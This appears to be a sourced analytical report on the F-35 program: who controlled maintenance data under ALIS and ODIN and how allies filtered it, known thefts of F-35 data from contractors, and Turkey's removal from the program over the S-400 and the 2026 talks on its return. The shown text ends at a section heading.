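During a flight, an F-35 stores mission and maintenance data on a removable memory device known as the "brick". After the flight, the ground crew put the brick into a reader and copy the maintenance data to the squadron's server. If an Italian F-35 returns from a patrol with a failing pump, for example, a mechanic sees the fault on a rugged laptop, replaces the pump and records the work. The new pump may come with an electronic record of its history and how many hours it has left.

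The squadron's server passes these records to a national server, the Central Point of Entry, which handles Italy's whole F-35 fleet. The national server sends them to the global hub, the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit, where the system orders another pump and Lockheed Martin's analysts look for reliability trends. Dave Scott, a Lockheed Martin vice president, said the servers communicate over encrypted military networks, according to Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016).

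The F-35 does not send maintenance reports in flight. The Register (2016) reported that the program had planned a live data link but scrapped it over "security concerns". FlightGlobal wrote in the same month that aircraft had to transmit data "even during" flights, but it was probably describing the original plan.

| Place | Who controlled it | What people there could see |
|---|---|---|
| Squadron server | The squadron | Faults, repairs, flying and training records for its own aircraft and people |
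| National server | The operating country | The records that its squadrons sent |
| Global hub | Lockheed Martin | Whatever the national servers of all the operating countries sent |

The program office also used the data that reached the hub. Both the national servers and the hub had separate machines for classified and unclassified data, so classifying a record did not by itself stop it from leaving the country.

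Unlike Lockheed Martin, which could learn from every fleet, a squadron learned mostly from its own aircraft. American squadrons used ALIS to send the company questions about faults, but they told GAO that they could not search the questions other squadrons had sent. Some waited months for an answer that another squadron might already have had.

### Why operators objected

Thousands of maintenance records together can show how a country uses its air force, even if a single record of a broken pump reveals little. The program office listed pilots' names, aircraft locations and aircraft availability among the data that foreign operators could block, according to FlightGlobal's *Lockheed to build ALIS data transfer controls*. Anyone who tracked locations and availability for a few weeks could tell where a country had moved its F-35s and how many were ready to fly. A sudden increase in flying hours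 might reveal that the country was preparing an operation.

The War Zone's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions* suggested that the data might also include flight paths, video, and the positions of radars the aircraft had detected. Crews take such information off the aircraft for debriefing, but the article did not establish that all of it went to Fort Worth. The program office's shorter list is therefore better evidence of what the hub received.

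Pilots' training and flight records raised a legal problem because some countries protect them under privacy law. The program office told FlightGlobal in 2016 that most partners would not approve ALIS for their national networks unless they could inspect the data.

Some objections were more about Lockheed Martin than the US government. Allies often share intelligence after removing details that might expose their sources, but ALIS automatically sent information to a private company that hackers might attack. In 2018, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that the program had still not fixed some weaknesses found in earlier cybersecurity tests. Partners therefore wanted to check the data entering their networks as well as the data leaving them.

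### The threat to leave

In June 2019 Defense News reported that at least two countries had threatened to leave the program over the data. The publication had obtained Pentagon documents marked "for official use only". According to one, these countries would either pull out or stop sending any data to the United States unless the program dealt with the problem.

The documents did not name the countries. They traced the partners' concerns to Australia's 2013 review of the security of ALIS data, and Norway and Italy were also working on ways to protect their data, but none of this shows that any of the three made a threat. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who had run the program since 2017, said that nobody was pulling out and that "no one ever said those words to me". A country could still have made a threat to another official or before he took over.

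The threat to stop sending data was probably more credible than the threat to leave the program. A country that left would have to replace its aircraft and settle its debts to the program, while a country that stopped sending data could keep flying, at least for a while. Without the data, Lockheed Martin would lose information it used to improve the aircraft for everyone.

The Pentagon had been slow to treat the matter as a fault in the system. Partners complained for years before Todd Mellon, then the program office's top civilian, ordered staff in December 2016 to list it as a category 1 deficiency, the label for the most serious technical problems. The American services had less at stake because their data stayed in their own country, and one document described them as "ambivalent" about the issue.

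The partners got much of what they wanted, whereas Britain had not obtained the source code through its public threat in 2006. The partners' request was easier to grant than Britain's because a filter would protect allied secrets without revealing American ones. It is unclear how much the partners' threats contributed, because their date is unknown and the program office was already planning to study a filter in October 2016.

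### What an operator can hold back

Some countries worked on their own solutions without waiting for the program. Foreign operators wrote temporary software patches to control what ALIS sent, and Australia planned an interim product that it could share with other partners. Italy was developing its own hardware and software to filter out sensitive data.

The program's version began as a "sovereign data gateway", which would sit on each country's national server, the last point before the data left for the United States. The program office said the gateway would let a country inspect data going to and from the hub, and block, change or delay anything sensitive.

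In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26.1 million contract to develop the tool, by then called Sovereign Data Management. The War Zone reported that the international partners paid for all of it, but FlightGlobal reported that they paid $5.5 million and that the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy paid the rest, about four-fifths of the total. FlightGlobal's account is more convincing because it gives a sum for each service.

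By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the tool, and the program was introducing it in the Asia-Pacific region. The tool let them review each message and block it if necessary. A version planned for 2020 was meant to let a country withhold part of a message and send the rest. Without this feature, a country that wanted to report a worn part but hide the aircraft's base might have to block the whole report. Although the tool was already in use, Winter could not say when the program would remove or downgrade the category 1 deficiency.

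How much a country loses by blocking data depends on which data it blocks. It should lose little by removing a pilot's name, which an engineer studying a pump does not need. If it withholds the pump's operating hours, the program office and Lockheed Martin cannot judge as well when the pump needs attention, and the country may have to carry out extra inspections to be safe. Lockheed Martin will also find it harder to supply the right parts, and aircraft may spend longer on the ground.

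Delaying data is often better than blocking it. A report that arrives two weeks late still helps engineers study wear, but is much less useful for locating the aircraft. But some facts are hard to hide from a supplier. If a squadron orders a part for urgent delivery to an unfamiliar base, the supplier can infer roughly where the aircraft is, even if the location report was blocked.

### Flying without a connection

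A country can control its maintenance data and still depend on the network. It can store the data at home on its own servers, which ALIS provided from early on, but it also needs a filter to decide which data leave. Neither storage nor a filter enables it to operate while disconnected, because it must then keep its aircraft safe and supplied with parts without sending or receiving any data.

The usual estimate that an F-35 fleet can operate offline for 30 days combines two claims. Scott told Defense News that a squadron could work independently and store data for about 30 days without connecting to its national server. The Pentagon told GAO that the whole fleet could operate without a connection for up to 30 days while mechanics tracked their work offline. Neither described a mechanism that would stop the aircraft from flying after 30 days.

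General Ellen Pawlikowski, who then ran Air Force Materiel Command, compared ALIS to a laptop, which works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Mechanics could refuel an F-35 and replace a part without ALIS if they had the spare. But they eventually had to report the repair so that the supply system would replace the spare.

The two claims also concern different breaks in the network. Scott's figure applies only to a squadron at a remote base that loses touch with its national server, as might happen after a satellite failure. In a dispute with Washington, the squadron's link to the national server might still work while the national server's link to Fort Worth was cut.

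GAO was more worried about a central failure. In 2016 it warned that all data from the American fleet passed through one national server and the hub, with no backup, and that a failure of either "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". Bogdan, the head of the program office, said there was "absolutely" no truth to claims that losing ALIS could ground the fleet. Both could be right, because aircraft can fly while their logistics system is offline. The program office planned to buy two more hubs as backups, but by 2019 there was still only one.

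There was also little proof that the fleet could operate for 30 days without a connection. After the Marine Corps sent F-35s to Japan, GAO found that it was "uncertain how long the F-35 can effectively operate" if ALIS became disconnected, as Marine Corps Times' *The Corps struggles to maintain the F-35 overseas* (2018) reported. GAO recommended testing the aircraft offline for long periods in different conditions. The Pentagon agreed, but by December 2019 it still had not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly disconnected. Some years later, Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force F-35 Wing Commander Makes Pitch for Help from Industry* reported that Colonel David Berkland, commander of an American F-35 wing in Alaska, had named reliability during disconnected operations as one of the challenges his wing was working on.

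American squadrons already had some practice working around ALIS. The system often signaled that an aircraft should stay on the ground because the electronic record of a part was missing or wrong. At one base, commanders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 such errors. Another commander told GAO that he usually wanted the errors fixed first but would accept the risk in wartime. Staff at one base spent an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have recorded. They also feared that someone working from spreadsheets would overlook a real fault. These squadrons still had ALIS and contractors to help them, so a fleet cut off from both would have a harder time.

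Spare parts may be the first thing to run out for a country that loses its data connection in a dispute with Washington. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the countries in the program share most sources of spare parts, and since 2012 the US government has owned all parts that are not installed on an aircraft. A country that lost its connection might also lose access to these parts. The effect would be slower than that of the remote "kill switch" discussed in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025).

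### From ALIS to ODIN

The Pentagon decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN, mainly because ALIS worked badly. In February 2020 the program office promised that ODIN would mean less work for users, more aircraft ready to fly and faster software updates, according to ADBR, an Australian defense magazine. Those changes would help every operator, but none of them concerned who controlled the data.

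In November 2019 the Pentagon's head of acquisition told Congress that it was unclear who owned the data in ALIS, the F-35's maintenance system, because the data passed through Lockheed Martin's computers. Officials also told GAO that they had struggled to get the ALIS source code from the company and did not know how much of it they would be able to obtain.

Defense Daily's *ODIN Logistics Software for F-35 to Reach Field Next Year* described ODIN as cloud-based and owned by the U.S. government. Government ownership may reassure allies that distrust a private company with their flying records, but it does not help those worried about Washington. It also does not settle who owns the records that Italian or Norwegian aircraft produce.

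Some partners disliked the idea of replacing the servers at their bases with a cloud of shared remote computers. At a conference on the redesign, their representatives said that strict security rules would probably prevent their governments from accepting a cloud. A filter on a national server works because the data have to pass through it. If squadrons connected directly to a cloud under American control, each country would need another point to inspect its outgoing data.

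The change from ALIS to ODIN has taken much longer than planned. In March 2020 Lieutenant General Eric Fick, then head of the program, expected every unit to be using ODIN by December 2022, Defense Daily reported. The Air Force later expected to start delivering the software to squadrons in 2023. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still described ALIS as the system that tracked maintenance and ODIN as its replacement. Lockheed Martin remains closely involved, whoever owns the finished system. In February 2026 it received a $47.6 million order that included work on the transition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

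ODIN will also inherit some ALIS software. For the fourth year in a row, DOT&E urged the program to fix the security weaknesses in ALIS, and check the fixes, before moving its software to ODIN. The test team completed only three of the nine F-35 cybersecurity tests planned for fiscal year 2025, largely because it had lost staff. Even Israel, which reportedly has the right to operate outside ALIS, expects to need American help with the move to ODIN. The F-35 Joint Program Office plans to hire Lockheed Martin to support Israel's ODIN upgrades and maintain its "Virtual Private ALIS Cloud" server from fiscal year 2027.

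## Thefts of F-35 data from contractors

Hackers stole F-35 design and test documents from the program's suppliers, but published accounts do not list source code among the losses. Secrecy was probably one reason for refusing to give allies the source code, so the thefts offer a partial test of whether withholding it protected the program's secrets.

| Case | Where the data was held | What was taken | Classification | Source code |
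|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions of 2007–2008, reported in 2009 | Two or three unnamed contractors; breaches reported in Turkey and another allied country | Several terabytes on design and electronics | Unclassified, according to officials | Not reported, but investigators could not tell exactly what was taken |
| Su Bin conspiracy, 2008–2014 | An unnamed company, probably American | A flight test plan and what Su called "blueprints" | Export-controlled; prosecutors did not call it classified | Not among the items named |
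| Australian subcontractor, 2016 | A small engineering firm in Adelaide | F-35 data, among 30 gigabytes on several programs | Export-controlled but not classified | Not among the items named |
| BAE Systems audit, 2008 (withdrawn) | BAE's facilities in the United States | No loss shown | The audit concerned classified technology | No loss shown |

### The intrusions reported in 2009

In April 2009, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics. Six current and former officials confirmed to them that hackers had repeatedly broken into the program. The intrusions went back to at least 2007, and investigators were still finding evidence of them in 2008. The hackers had entered through the networks of two or three contractors.

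Lockheed Martin's finance chief, Bruce Tanner, said the company believed the Journal was wrong about successful attacks, according to *Lockheed says F-35 classified data not breached*, a Reuters report in International Business Times. But he specifically denied only a breach of classified information, and qualified that denial with "to our knowledge". A senior defense official then confirmed to the Associated Press that hackers had breached the program nearly two years earlier, but said they had not compromised classified information. The breach is well established, but the figure of several terabytes depends on the Journal's unnamed sources.

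The identity of the hackers is less certain. One of the Journal's sources said investigators had traced the intrusions to known Chinese internet addresses with a "high level of certainty". The Chinese embassy called such allegations fabricated, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press said it was unclear who was responsible.

Officials told the Journal that the hackers had not reached the most sensitive material because the program kept it on computers with no internet connection. They said the flight controls and sensors were also physically isolated from the public internet. If the program stored the source code for those systems the same way, the hackers could not have reached it just by entering a supplier's ordinary network.

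This is the best public evidence that dividing up the program's information limited the losses, but the hackers encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had stolen. Officials therefore seem to have based their assurance on where the program kept its secrets. The hackers also compromised the system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight. The Journal's sources did not say whether this exposed only data or also some of the system's software.

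### Su Bin and the flight test plan

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aircraft cable trade, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to steal American military data between 2008 and 2014. The two, both Chinese military officers, broke into companies' computers and emailed him lists of files. He told them which files to steal and translated some of what they took. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and his lawyers for 30.

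The conspirators' main known target was the C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing. Su also admitted exchanging emails showing that F-22 and F-35 documents had been stolen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage and the Chinese government* reports that one of these documents was a company's internal flight test plan for the F-35, which Su translated and then passed to contacts in China.

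Su wrote that the F-35 material would help China catch up quickly and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders", according to Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016). He had a reason to exaggerate because he hoped to sell what the group stole. He had complained that one Chinese company was too stingy when it paid $5,000 for C-17 data. A flight test plan could help a rival organize its own tests, but it would probably reveal little about how the F-35's software recognizes a radar.

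Prosecutors described the stolen data as sensitive and export-controlled. Su's guilty plea covered computer intrusion and illegal arms exports, neither of which requires the data to be classified. The public accounts do not name the company that lost the F-35 test plan. It was most likely American, because the Justice Department's account concerned American companies, although The Register reported allegations that the group had also broken into contractors in Europe.

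According to one of Su's emails, the hackers had found C-17 data on a "secret network" at Boeing that was normally physically isolated and opened only to project staff who had verified their codes. The claim may be a boast, and it concerned a different aircraft at a different company. If it is true, however, isolation may protect secrets less well than the 2009 assurances about isolated computers suggested.

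Even the size of the C-17 theft is unclear. Prosecutors wrote that one of the hackers had claimed 85,000 files, while Segal, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the number at about 630,000. Neither figure measures how much F-35 material the group obtained.

### A subcontractor in Adelaide

In July 2016 a hacker broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, including information on the F-35 and the P-8 surveillance aircraft. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, learned of the breach only in November, according to *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017). The public heard about it in October 2017.

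iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* reported that the firm was "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contractors. It had passed vetting under ITAR, the American rules on who may receive the data, but a firm could satisfy those rules without being able to protect the data. Mitchell Clarke, who managed the agency's response, noted that the vetting was not particularly thorough.

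Christopher Pyne, the responsible minister, said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified, while Clarke called the hack "extensive and extreme", according to First 5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data*. Both could be right, because unclassified data can be very detailed. Clarke said one stolen diagram of a navy ship showed that the captain's chair was a metre from the navigator's, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*. Pyne said he did not know whether the thief worked for a government or another company.

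The program's limits on what suppliers could see probably reduced the damage, since a firm so far down the supply chain would have had no obvious need for the core software. But the firm worked on several military programs, so a single break-in exposed information about each of them.

### The withdrawn audit of BAE Systems

In March 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that F-35 technology "may have been compromised by unauthorized access" at BAE Systems. The auditors had examined security at the British company's American facilities. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, obtained the report under freedom of information law and made its findings public in *Pentagon IG*.

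The auditors found no evidence that anyone had compromised the technology, FlightGlobal reported. They mainly criticized the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that was supposed to check contractors' security. The agency could not establish whether BAE had submitted its required security audits for 2001 to 2003. It also had not challenged BAE's claim that its internal audits were privileged and that the government could not see them. BAE's own reports had identified more weaknesses than the agency's inspectors had.

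BAE objected strongly and met with the inspector general's staff that summer. On 23 October the inspector general's office withdrew the report because it lacked "sufficient appropriate evidence" for its conclusion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD IG Gives Mea Culpa*. The office did not plan to issue a corrected version. Inspectors general rarely withdraw a finished report, as the Center for Public Integrity's *IG hopes report will just go away* noted.

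The withdrawn report is therefore not evidence that BAE lost F-35 secrets. But the withdrawal did not clear the Defense Security Service, which had agreed to monitor contractors better. Its director had told Congress in April that the agency was "broken across the board" when she took over two years earlier. If supervision was that poor, the lack of recorded breaches at BAE is only weak evidence that none occurred.

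The auditors had also worried that information might reach foreign competitors. BAE was helping to build the Eurofighter Typhoon, which competed with the F-35 for export orders, so it could have benefited commercially from what it learned. But the audit concerned a company working inside the United States, and its findings were not evidence of how well the British government would have protected the source code.

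### Partner governments and suppliers

None of the four cases shows a partner government losing F-35 secrets. The reported breach in Turkey comes closest, but the Journal's sources did not say whether the hackers entered a government network or a company's. The Adelaide firm was in a partner country but held its data as a supplier. Withholding the source code from the Australian government could not have protected the drawings the firm needed for its work.

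Suppliers were the better-documented source of losses, and those in the United States were also vulnerable. Boeing, for example, lost the C-17 files from computers in California. Employees with authorized access can also take information, and keeping it off the internet does little to stop them. Kidwell's *A case of economic espionage* describes an investigation that American agents opened in 2014 into Yu Long, an engineer in Connecticut who worked on engines for the F-22 and F-35. He had told people outside his company that he intended to return to China and do research there using knowledge and materials from his job.

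Hackers also attacked Lockheed Martin itself. In May 2011 the company said it had detected an attack "almost immediately" and that no program data had been compromised, according to MPR News' *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage* (2011). Withholding the source code from allies did not protect Lockheed Martin's own copy, so the company's security mattered at least as much for keeping the code secret.

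The refusal to share the code probably reduced the risk to it by limiting the number of copies. The thefts make that risk look serious, because hackers attacked the program for years and found suppliers with weak defenses. But keeping the code on isolated computers may have protected it more than withholding it from allies did. In principle, the United States could have required a partner to isolate its copy too, or let the partner's engineers read the code at an American site. Either arrangement would have increased the number of people who could leak the code, but the second would not have put a copy on a foreign network.

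The partner governments' apparently clean record is little evidence that they could have kept the source code safe, because they never had it. The known thefts also cannot explain why Washington first withheld the code, because Britain was already demanding more access in 2006, before the earliest of these reported intrusions.

The most relevant official evidence is a classified report, *Audit of Controls over protecting and releasing special program information*, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed in February 2007. It dealt specifically with the F-35's foreign partners. The office's auditors later followed up on the report's recommendations, so the first audit had evidently found something to improve. The public cannot tell whether the problem was a real loss, a risk of one, or poor paperwork.

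Counts of known espionage cases have a similar limitation. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington research institute CSIS, dated 74 percent of its 152 incidents to 2010–2020. CSIS cautioned that the rise might partly reflect greater public attention and government willingness to name China. Such a list also omits undetected thefts, and the Australian authorities took about four months to learn of the Adelaide theft.

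The Pentagon said in 2009 that it did not comment on actual or alleged intrusions, because confirming that one had succeeded or failed could help an attacker. Officials would also have had a strong reason to keep a theft of the source code secret. The lack of any public report of such a theft is therefore some evidence, but far from proof, that the code remained safe.

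## Turkey's removal from the program

In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system that combines radars with long-range missiles. American officials feared that Russia could learn to detect the F-35 by watching it on the S-400's radar, without stealing any documents or code. Turkey had been a partner for 17 years, had a seat on the program's governing board and supplied about a thousand of the aircraft's parts. The partnership agreement contained no procedure for expelling a member.

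### From the purchase to the announcement

Turkey had wanted long-range air defenses for years. It dropped a planned purchase from China in 2015 and said that Western suppliers would not offer acceptable terms, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. It then agreed to buy Russia's S-400 for about $2.5 billion and completed the deal in December 2017. A year later Washington approved a possible $3.5 billion sale of the US Patriot system, but Turkey went ahead with the S-400.

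American accounts of the Patriot offer differ. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) said the administration had made several offers to move Turkey to the front of the line. *Lawmakers say Trump is locked into Turkey sanctions* (Mehta and Gould, 2019) reported that, the day before that statement, President Donald Trump had expressed sympathy for Turkey and blamed the Obama administration for refusing to sell it Patriots until after it had bought the S-400. His explanation is incomplete at best, because he had been president for eleven months when Turkey completed the purchase.

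In June 2018 Turkey formally received its first F-35 at Lockheed Martin's factory in Texas. The aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training and never entered service in Turkey. On 1 April 2019 the Pentagon suspended the delivery of two aircraft. In June it warned that it would stop training Turkish personnel by 31 July unless Turkey gave up the S-400, but Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that "none of the steps we are taking are irreversible" (US Department of Defense, 2019).

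The first S-400 shipment arrived near Ankara on 12 July. Five days later, the White House announced that the purchase made Turkey's continued involvement with the F-35 "impossible". Aviation International News' *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) reported that Turkish staff lost their access to the program office, and that the Pentagon gave the Turkish pilots and mechanics who were training at Luke Air Force Base until the end of the month to go home.

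### What the radar could learn

A stealth aircraft still reflects a little radar energy, and the amount depends on the radar's frequency and its direction from the aircraft. The Pentagon argued that if Turkey operated the F-35 and the S-400 in the same area, Russia would gain access to detailed data on those reflections (Taylor, 2019, *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship*).

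The published statements do not describe the method, but it would probably work like this. Turkish F-35s would fly near the radar day after day, and because the operators would know where each one was, they could pick its faint echo out of the background and record it from many angles. Russian engineers who obtained the recordings could then adjust the radar's software to recognize the same echo from an F-35 whose position they did not know. Lord therefore objected to having what she called a "Russian intelligence collection platform" close to where the program housed and repaired the aircraft, Janes reported.

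Turkey called the claim baseless. In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish Foreign Ministry said it had proposed a working group with NATO's participation to study the problem. The ministry took Washington's failure to answer as proof of prejudice. Senior Turkish officials also suggested they could reduce the risk.

The American argument is plausible, but no public evidence shows how much information the S-400 would have gathered about the F-35, or how quickly. The refusal to form a working group doesn't prove prejudice, because a serious joint study would have required American engineers to discuss how visible the F-35 was to a particular radar, which is among the things they most wanted to keep secret. But the refusal left Turkey unable to test the claim that led to its removal.

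Withholding the source code could not have helped with this problem, because the aircraft's radar echo comes mainly from its shape and materials, which every country that receives an F-35 gets. The United States could protect them only by controlling which countries had the aircraft and what they kept near it.

### Removing a partner without an expulsion clause

Taylor, an American army officer writing before the removal, found that the production memorandum allowed members to end the agreement by mutual consent or to withdraw individually, but had no provision for expelling a member.

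The memorandum let each country stop transfers of equipment, information or finished aircraft under its own laws. This right gave the United States far more power than it gave a member like Norway, which could refuse to export a part to Turkey. The United States is the first owner of every F-35 produced, so it could refuse to hand over the aircraft. It could therefore take away nearly everything that membership provided while Turkey formally remained a member.

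| Date | Step against Turkey | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Blocked funds for deliveries until the State Department reported on the S-400 | Congress |
| April 2019 | Suspended delivery of two aircraft | Pentagon |
| July 2019 | Announced Turkey's removal | White House and Pentagon |
| December 2019 | Banned the transfer of F-35s to Turkey by law | Congress |
| December 2020 | Imposed sanctions on Turkey's defense procurement agency and four of its officials | Trump administration |
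| April 2021 | Gave formal notice that Turkey's participation had ended | Pentagon |

Congress had pressed for Turkey's removal long before the S-400 arrived. Members began proposing restrictions in 2017. In May and June 2018, both chambers passed defense bills that would have held up deliveries, and the Senate's version also advised removing Turkey from the program, according to Egeli (2018), in *The fighter jet that could break US-Turkey defense relations*. James Mattis, then defense secretary, asked Congress to hold off. Congress instead asked the Pentagon for a report, which failed to persuade lawmakers that Turkey would safeguard the F-35's technology.

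The December 2019 ban mattered most in the long run. Until then, the president could have resumed deliveries. Afterwards, the secretaries of defense and state first had to certify to Congress that Turkey no longer had the S-400.

It is harder to tell how much say the other partners had. Lord said they were "aligned" with the decision, but the United States took every step in the table. The White House statement mentioned NATO's commitments but not the other F-35 partners. Taylor thought the partners could have raised a complaint against Turkey under the memorandum's rules on protecting data, but he did not know whether anyone had used its dispute procedure.

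Washington needed the partners to complete the removal. According to TRT World's *US formally removes Turkey from F-35 programme* (2021), an American official told Turkey's Anadolu Agency that the 2006 memorandum had been cancelled and that a new one left Turkey out. Atalayar's *US removes Turkey from F-35 fighter programme* reported that the United States had renewed the program with the seven remaining partners. Their participation in a new agreement is better evidence of their consent than Lord's remark, but by then Turkey had been shut out for almost two years, and partners that refused would have put their own places in doubt.

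The official did not explain how the others could cancel an agreement that Turkey had also signed. If they used the clause for ending it by mutual consent, Turkey should have had to agree. İsmail Demir, who ran the Turkish procurement agency, argued that a partner could not be excluded "just by saying 'we took you out'". In *Turkey Hints at Suing the U.S. Government to Enforce its Rights*, Defense Mirror interpreted his remarks as a hint of legal action. He had a reasonable case based on the agreement's text, but even a successful claim to membership would not have overridden the American ban on transfers.

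### Replacing the Turkish suppliers

The Pentagon said that Turkish companies made more than 900 F-35 parts. GAO later reported the program office's count of 1,005 airframe and engine parts, some of which had only one supplier. Lord expected the move to new suppliers to cost $500 million to $600 million and to finish by March 2020. American firms would take over the parts at first, and companies in other countries could compete for the work later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lord* (2019).

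Moving parts production out of Turkey took much longer. The Pentagon told the program to stop placing orders in Turkey after March 2020, but Turkish firms would keep supplying parts for aircraft due for delivery through 2022. By December 2019 the program had identified a new supplier for every Turkish-made part, though about 15 parts still had to reach the required production rate. Lockheed Martin's representatives told GAO that preparing the new suppliers would take more than a year. Each supplier also had to pass qualification and testing.

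The program was already short of parts. Between August 2017 and July 2019, the number of parts that reached Lockheed Martin late rose from under 2,000 to more than 10,000, while the program was preparing to increase production from 141 aircraft in 2019 to 169 in 2022. Taylor cited an estimate that removing Turkey would delay 50 to 75 aircraft by 18 to 24 months. The program office told GAO that it expected no such disruption as long as it kept accepting Turkish parts, so it continued to buy them after Turkey's removal.

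Lord said in a Pentagon news story carried by DefenceTalk that Turkey stood to lose more than $9 billion in future work over the life of the program. Breaking Defense later described this sum as lost profits, but Lord was referring to "projected workshare", the value of the contracts, and the profits would have been much smaller. Comparing the $9 billion with the Pentagon's $500–600 million exaggerates the difference in what each side lost, because it sets decades of Turkish sales against a one-time American expense. The Pentagon's estimate also would not have covered any increase in the price of replacement parts.

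The United States could easily afford to replace Turkey, at an estimated cost of less than half the $1.4 billion that Turkey says it had paid into the program. Turkish firms kept supplying parts for about three years after Turkey's removal was announced because nobody else was ready to make some of them, but this did not get Turkey any aircraft.

Turkey could have pressed harder by stopping parts deliveries in 2019. That might have caused the delays that program officials feared, but Turkish companies would have lost their remaining income and Turkey would have damaged its case for returning. The threat also weakened as each new supplier qualified. A partner that makes something harder to replace, such as the rear fuselage that BAE Systems builds in Britain, could cause more disruption, and for longer, but it would also have to choose between using its leverage and keeping the work.

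The United States could remove a partner from the program at a modest cost, but it couldn't quickly make that partner change its policy. Turkey took delivery of the S-400 despite American threats to withhold the aircraft and production work, and despite the likelihood of sanctions, and it kept the system for more than seven years.

### Aircraft and money left behind

According to GAO, the program did not send Turkey any of the aircraft or material it had paid for, and began reallocating the material. Sources disagree about how many jets there were and what happened to them. Atalayar wrote in 2021 that the United States was holding four completed jets, while Janes reported in 2023 that Turkey had accepted six and that the US Air Force had since absorbed them. Bianet wrote in December 2026 that six were still in storage. The last two accounts may both be true, because GAO had reported a plan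 to store the jets until the Pentagon could certify that they would fit into the Air Force's fleet.

American and Turkish officials met in January 2023 to discuss compensation for the $1.4 billion and other legal claims, and planned another round in Ankara that spring. They do not seem to have settled the matter. In late 2026 Turkish defense minister Yaşar Güler was still asking Washington to take into account Turkey's investment since the start of the program, according to Dnews' *Τι σημαίνει το «παζάρι» Τραμπ-Ερντογάν για τα F-35*.

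### The talks on Turkey's return

Turkey meanwhile looked for other fighters. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) reported that Turkey signed a preliminary agreement with Britain in July 2025 to buy Eurofighter Typhoons, after Germany approved its request for 40. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan raised the F-35 again with Trump that September. According to JNS's *US envoy*, by December the American ambassador, Tom Barrack, was calling the talks the most fruitful in nearly a decade, but he repeated that Turkey could neither operate nor possess the S-400.

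At the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, Trump said he would lift the sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, 2026). He called a sale of F-35s "something we definitely would consider" (Axios, *Trump signals openness to selling Turkey F-35 fighter jets*, 2026). But his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told Congress a month earlier that the law did not allow Turkey back while it kept the S-400 (Brody, *Still a Flight Risk*, 2026). Eighteen members of Congress wrote to oppose Turkey's return (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). On 22 July, the State Department told Congress that Turkey had not yet met the conditions for a sale.

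On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400 and said, "We're going to get Turkey the F-35s." Güler confirmed that Turkey was ready to give the system up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was more careful, saying that he and Rubio would first have to validate the transfer and that Trump would then have the option of supplying the aircraft, according to Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026).

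Turkey still needs somewhere to send its S-400 system. It has been discussing a transfer to the United Arab Emirates since July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Proto Thema's *Ο Ερντογάν βιάζεται να κλείσει το «deal» με τον Τραμπ*, and the press has also named Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. One reported plan would place the system in Saudi Arabia under Turkish operational control, but that would probably fail the legal test because Turkey would still possess it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has said that any transfer to a third country needs Moscow's approval, so Russia may be able to delay Turkey's return to the program.

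The law also requires Turkey to give credible assurances that it will not acquire the S-400 again. American officials must certify that since July 2019 Turkey has bought no other Russian equipment that could endanger the F-35. They can waive the ban only 90 days after the certification, so even a certification in December would not permit a transfer before March 2027.

Güler wants an agreement by the end of the year, before Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January. The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026) reported that ending the sanctions would require action by Congress. But JINSA (2026), an American institute that opposes selling Turkey the F-35, accepted that the president could begin lifting them, subject to congressional review. This view is somewhat more credible because it weakens the institute's own case. Israel also opposes the sale,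 saying it would erode Israel's military advantage, which American law commits the United States to preserving.

Trump and Güler may also have different deals in mind. Trump spoke of supplying aircraft, while Güler asked for Turkey's "return to the F-35 program" and for all 100 aircraft on the original terms. Bianet reported that Turkey is seeking 40 or more. If Turkey only buys aircraft, it will presumably be a foreign military sales customer without a seat on the board, and its manufacturers will need a separate agreement to win back any of their work.

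## The dispute of 2025 and 2026 over whether Washington could ground allied F-35s

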